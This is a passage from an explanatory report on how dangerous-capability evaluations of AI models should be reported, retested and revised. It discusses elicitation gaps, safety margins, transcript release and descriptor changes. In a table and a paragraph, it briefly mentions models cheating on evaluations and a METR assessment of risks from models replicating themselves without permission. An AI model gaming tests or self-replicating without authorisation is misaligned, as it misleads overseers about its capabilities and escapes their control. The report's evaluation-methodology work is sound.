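This headline figure is less certain than it looks, because few papers give test dates and most of the dates in the audit are estimates. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and used a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Both figures show a gap in the same direction, but neither is clearly right for the whole literature, since researchers who report dates may also choose their models more carefully.

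The figures on reporting don't depend on the index. Only 18.4% of the papers available to the audit in full text stated the evaluation date. Among articles on reasoning models, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. This can turn a finding that one small model failed without tools into a claim that AI can't do the job.

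Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how small omissions might add up. If nine test conditions each preserved 95% of a model's performance, and their effects were independent, the model would keep about 63% of its performance (0.95⁹). They acknowledge that the effects aren't independent, since more computation can partly compensate for a poor scaffold. Their audit doesn't show that any particular paper reached the wrong conclusion, because that would require rerunning the paper's tests. It covers academic studies of applied tasks, so it can't show how well AI companies report their safety tests.

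VERSIO-AI is a proposed 13-item checklist for studies that test an existing model on an applied task. For chemical and biological risks, *STREAM (ChemBio)* is closer to what is needed to support a threshold claim. Under it, testers report which model version they used, how that version relates to the released one, which safeguards were active and how they elicited performance.

More general guidance is coming from the US standards agency NIST, of which CAISI is part. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft NIST AI 800-2 in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft is voluntary and covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends that evaluators document their protocol settings, share details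 and data, and qualify their claims. It describes the release of transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice.

The Princeton researchers think the draft gives too little weight to reliability. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five attempts at each task. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly. They therefore want reports to show how results vary from run to run.

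Taken together, the guidance and the disputes above suggest a minimum report for a threshold claim.

| What to report | What it lets another tester do |
|---|---|
| The exact descriptor, condition set and cut score, with dates | Test the same claim |
| Model version, provider and active safeguards | Obtain the same system, or know that it is unavailable |
| Scaffold version, tools, budget, prices and attempts | Repeat the runs |
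| Settings tried and discarded, and effort spent | Judge the elicitation shortfall |
| How the tasks were divided between tuning and evaluation | Check for overfitting |
| Rules given to the model, cheating found and its effect on the score | Recalculate the result under another rule |
| Results by task and run, with uncertainty | See how close the verdict was |
| Who tested, with what access, and who approved publication | Judge the tester's independence |

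The provider belongs in the list because companies can serve the same model with different context lengths or store its parameters at lower precision. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare early results with published scores and investigate any large difference, in case they are testing a degraded version.

Without transcripts, evaluators can miss differences in even basic test conditions. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't specify whether to allow access, so CAISI discovered the difference by reading transcripts the others had posted.

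Publishing everything would be unwise for a test of weapons knowledge, and would let later models train on the answers. CAISI suggests releasing transcripts for a representative subset of tasks, or at least the configurations and the method of review. A company could also give the complete report to an outside tester, but readers would then need to know how free that tester is to publish. METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR understood that the teams were checking only for confidential information, and says their review changed none of its conclusions. But it warns the public not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight, since OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information.

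### When a result goes out of date

If the descriptor stays fixed, a finding that a model has reached a level holds unless someone discovers an error in the test. But a finding that it hasn't can become outdated within weeks, because a new scaffold or a price cut may add a better set-up to the condition set. AISI calls repeat evaluations essential for tracking capabilities over time, though deciding when to repeat them is difficult in practice.

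Company frameworks call for retesting after certain changes to a model or its deployment. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for a new assessment when a significant change, such as letting customers fine-tune a model or releasing its weights, means the existing report no longer reasonably applies. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, required a full assessment when a model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. The European Union's Code of Practice requires companies to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if they have reason to think the earlier justification no longer holds.

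A trigger based on the company's own actions can miss progress elsewhere, such as an outsider publishing a scaffold that doubles a model's score. Retesting at fixed intervals will eventually catch the improvement, but six months is a long time when useful scaffolds can spread in days. Between full tests, a company could run a small set of tasks near the cut score whenever a new scaffold, a large price cut or a new fine-tuning method appeared. A rise of more than a few points would trigger the full test.

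Retesting helps most when the developer can still act on the result. Redwood Research recommends approximating a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones and testing each in turn, but this depends on the model staying secure on the developer's servers. The developer can then add safeguards or withdraw access if capabilities rise dangerously. Once the weights are public, the developer can only warn people about any danger a retest finds.

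A safety margin covers the period before the next test. In a 2023 survey, Davidson and others estimated that many techniques applied after training improved benchmark performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. AISI uses a similar range for the benefit of elicitation. The estimates concern older models and don't translate directly into points on a particular test, but they are a reason not to count a model just below a threshold as safely below it.

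A tester can base the margin on recent score gains. If new scaffolds have been raising unchanged models' scores by about two points a month and the next full test is six months away, the margin is 12 points. With a cut score of 60%, the upper estimate would have to be 48% or lower. The model in the earlier example, with an upper estimate of 59%, would be below the level today but could reach it within a month. Progress is rarely this smooth, and a single advance like Naptime's would raise scores by more than the margin.

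Some safety margins rely on the assumption that models will show weaker precursor capabilities before dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart note that Anthropic's first policy and Google DeepMind's first framework explicitly included a safety buffer on this basis. They object that the gap may be smaller than expected, or that both kinds of capability may appear together. Their objection applies less to retests of an existing model than to forecasts about the next one, but better elicitation can also raise the precursor and the dangerous capability at once.

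A tester can make retesting easier by stating in advance which future changes a result covers. After evaluating GPT-5, METR found that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models replicating themselves without permission. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR checked whether that finding still applied. It estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (range 75 to 350 minutes) and found no changes in architecture, training incentives or access to tools that mattered to the risk, so the earlier finding covered the new model. Stating which changes a result covers is more useful than giving only an expiry date, because others can then see what would invalidate the result.

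### Changing the test or the descriptor

Retesting can change a result even when the model stays the same. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes. In January 2026 the estimate rose to 5 hours 20 minutes when METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, which used a revised set of tasks. In March METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. If a capability level had required a time horizon of five hours, Opus 4.5 would have reached it only after the tasks were revised, and the correction could have put it below the threshold again.

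These shifts are visible because METR re-estimated older models. If it had used the new suite only for new models, readers would have mistaken some of the effect of changing the test for progress in AI. A company that revises its conditions should likewise rerun some older models, including at least one just below the cut score and one just above it. This requires continued access to those models, their scaffolds and the old tasks. If a provider has withdrawn a model or changed the software behind its interface, the comparison may no longer be possible.

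Educators have been arguing about such revisions for longer. Suppose the pupils who just reach Proficient can't do everything the descriptor lists. A testing programme can raise the cut score until those who just reach it can, but then fewer pupils are Proficient and the results can't be compared with earlier years. Or it can rewrite the descriptor to match what the pupils do, which keeps the results comparable but may draw complaints that the programme has lowered the standard. In a 2017 evaluation of NAEP, the US National Academies asked the programme to revise descriptors where necessary to represent what pupils at each level know and can do.

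Both sides of this argument have a point because a level consists of a classification and the words that describe it. Every pupil keeps the same classification when the descriptor is rewritten, so in that sense the standard hasn't changed. But parents and politicians rely on the words, and if "can solve" becomes "can sometimes solve", the same label guarantees less. If the old words summarized results, the rewrite is a correction and need only be accurate. If they stated what pupils ought to achieve, it is a concession, and making it is a policy decision even if it began as a technical repair.

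Most AI thresholds describe a capability serious enough to require safeguards. If models meet the cut score without having that capability, the company should repair the test rather than weaken the descriptor. The descriptor itself may need rewriting if it is unattainable or if nobody can reproduce its baseline.

For any revision that could change a verdict, the company can run a bridge study like the one NAEP used when it moved from paper to tablets. The company would test the same models under the old and new conditions and publish both sets of verdicts. Suppose the cut score is 60%, and models A, B and C score 45%, 58% and 66% under the old conditions and 52%, 63% and 70% under the new ones. Only B changes level. The company could keep the 60% cut because the new conditions represent an attacker better, or raise it to about 65% to keep the old classifications. The scores aren't enough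 to choose between these options, but they show that the choice affects only model B.
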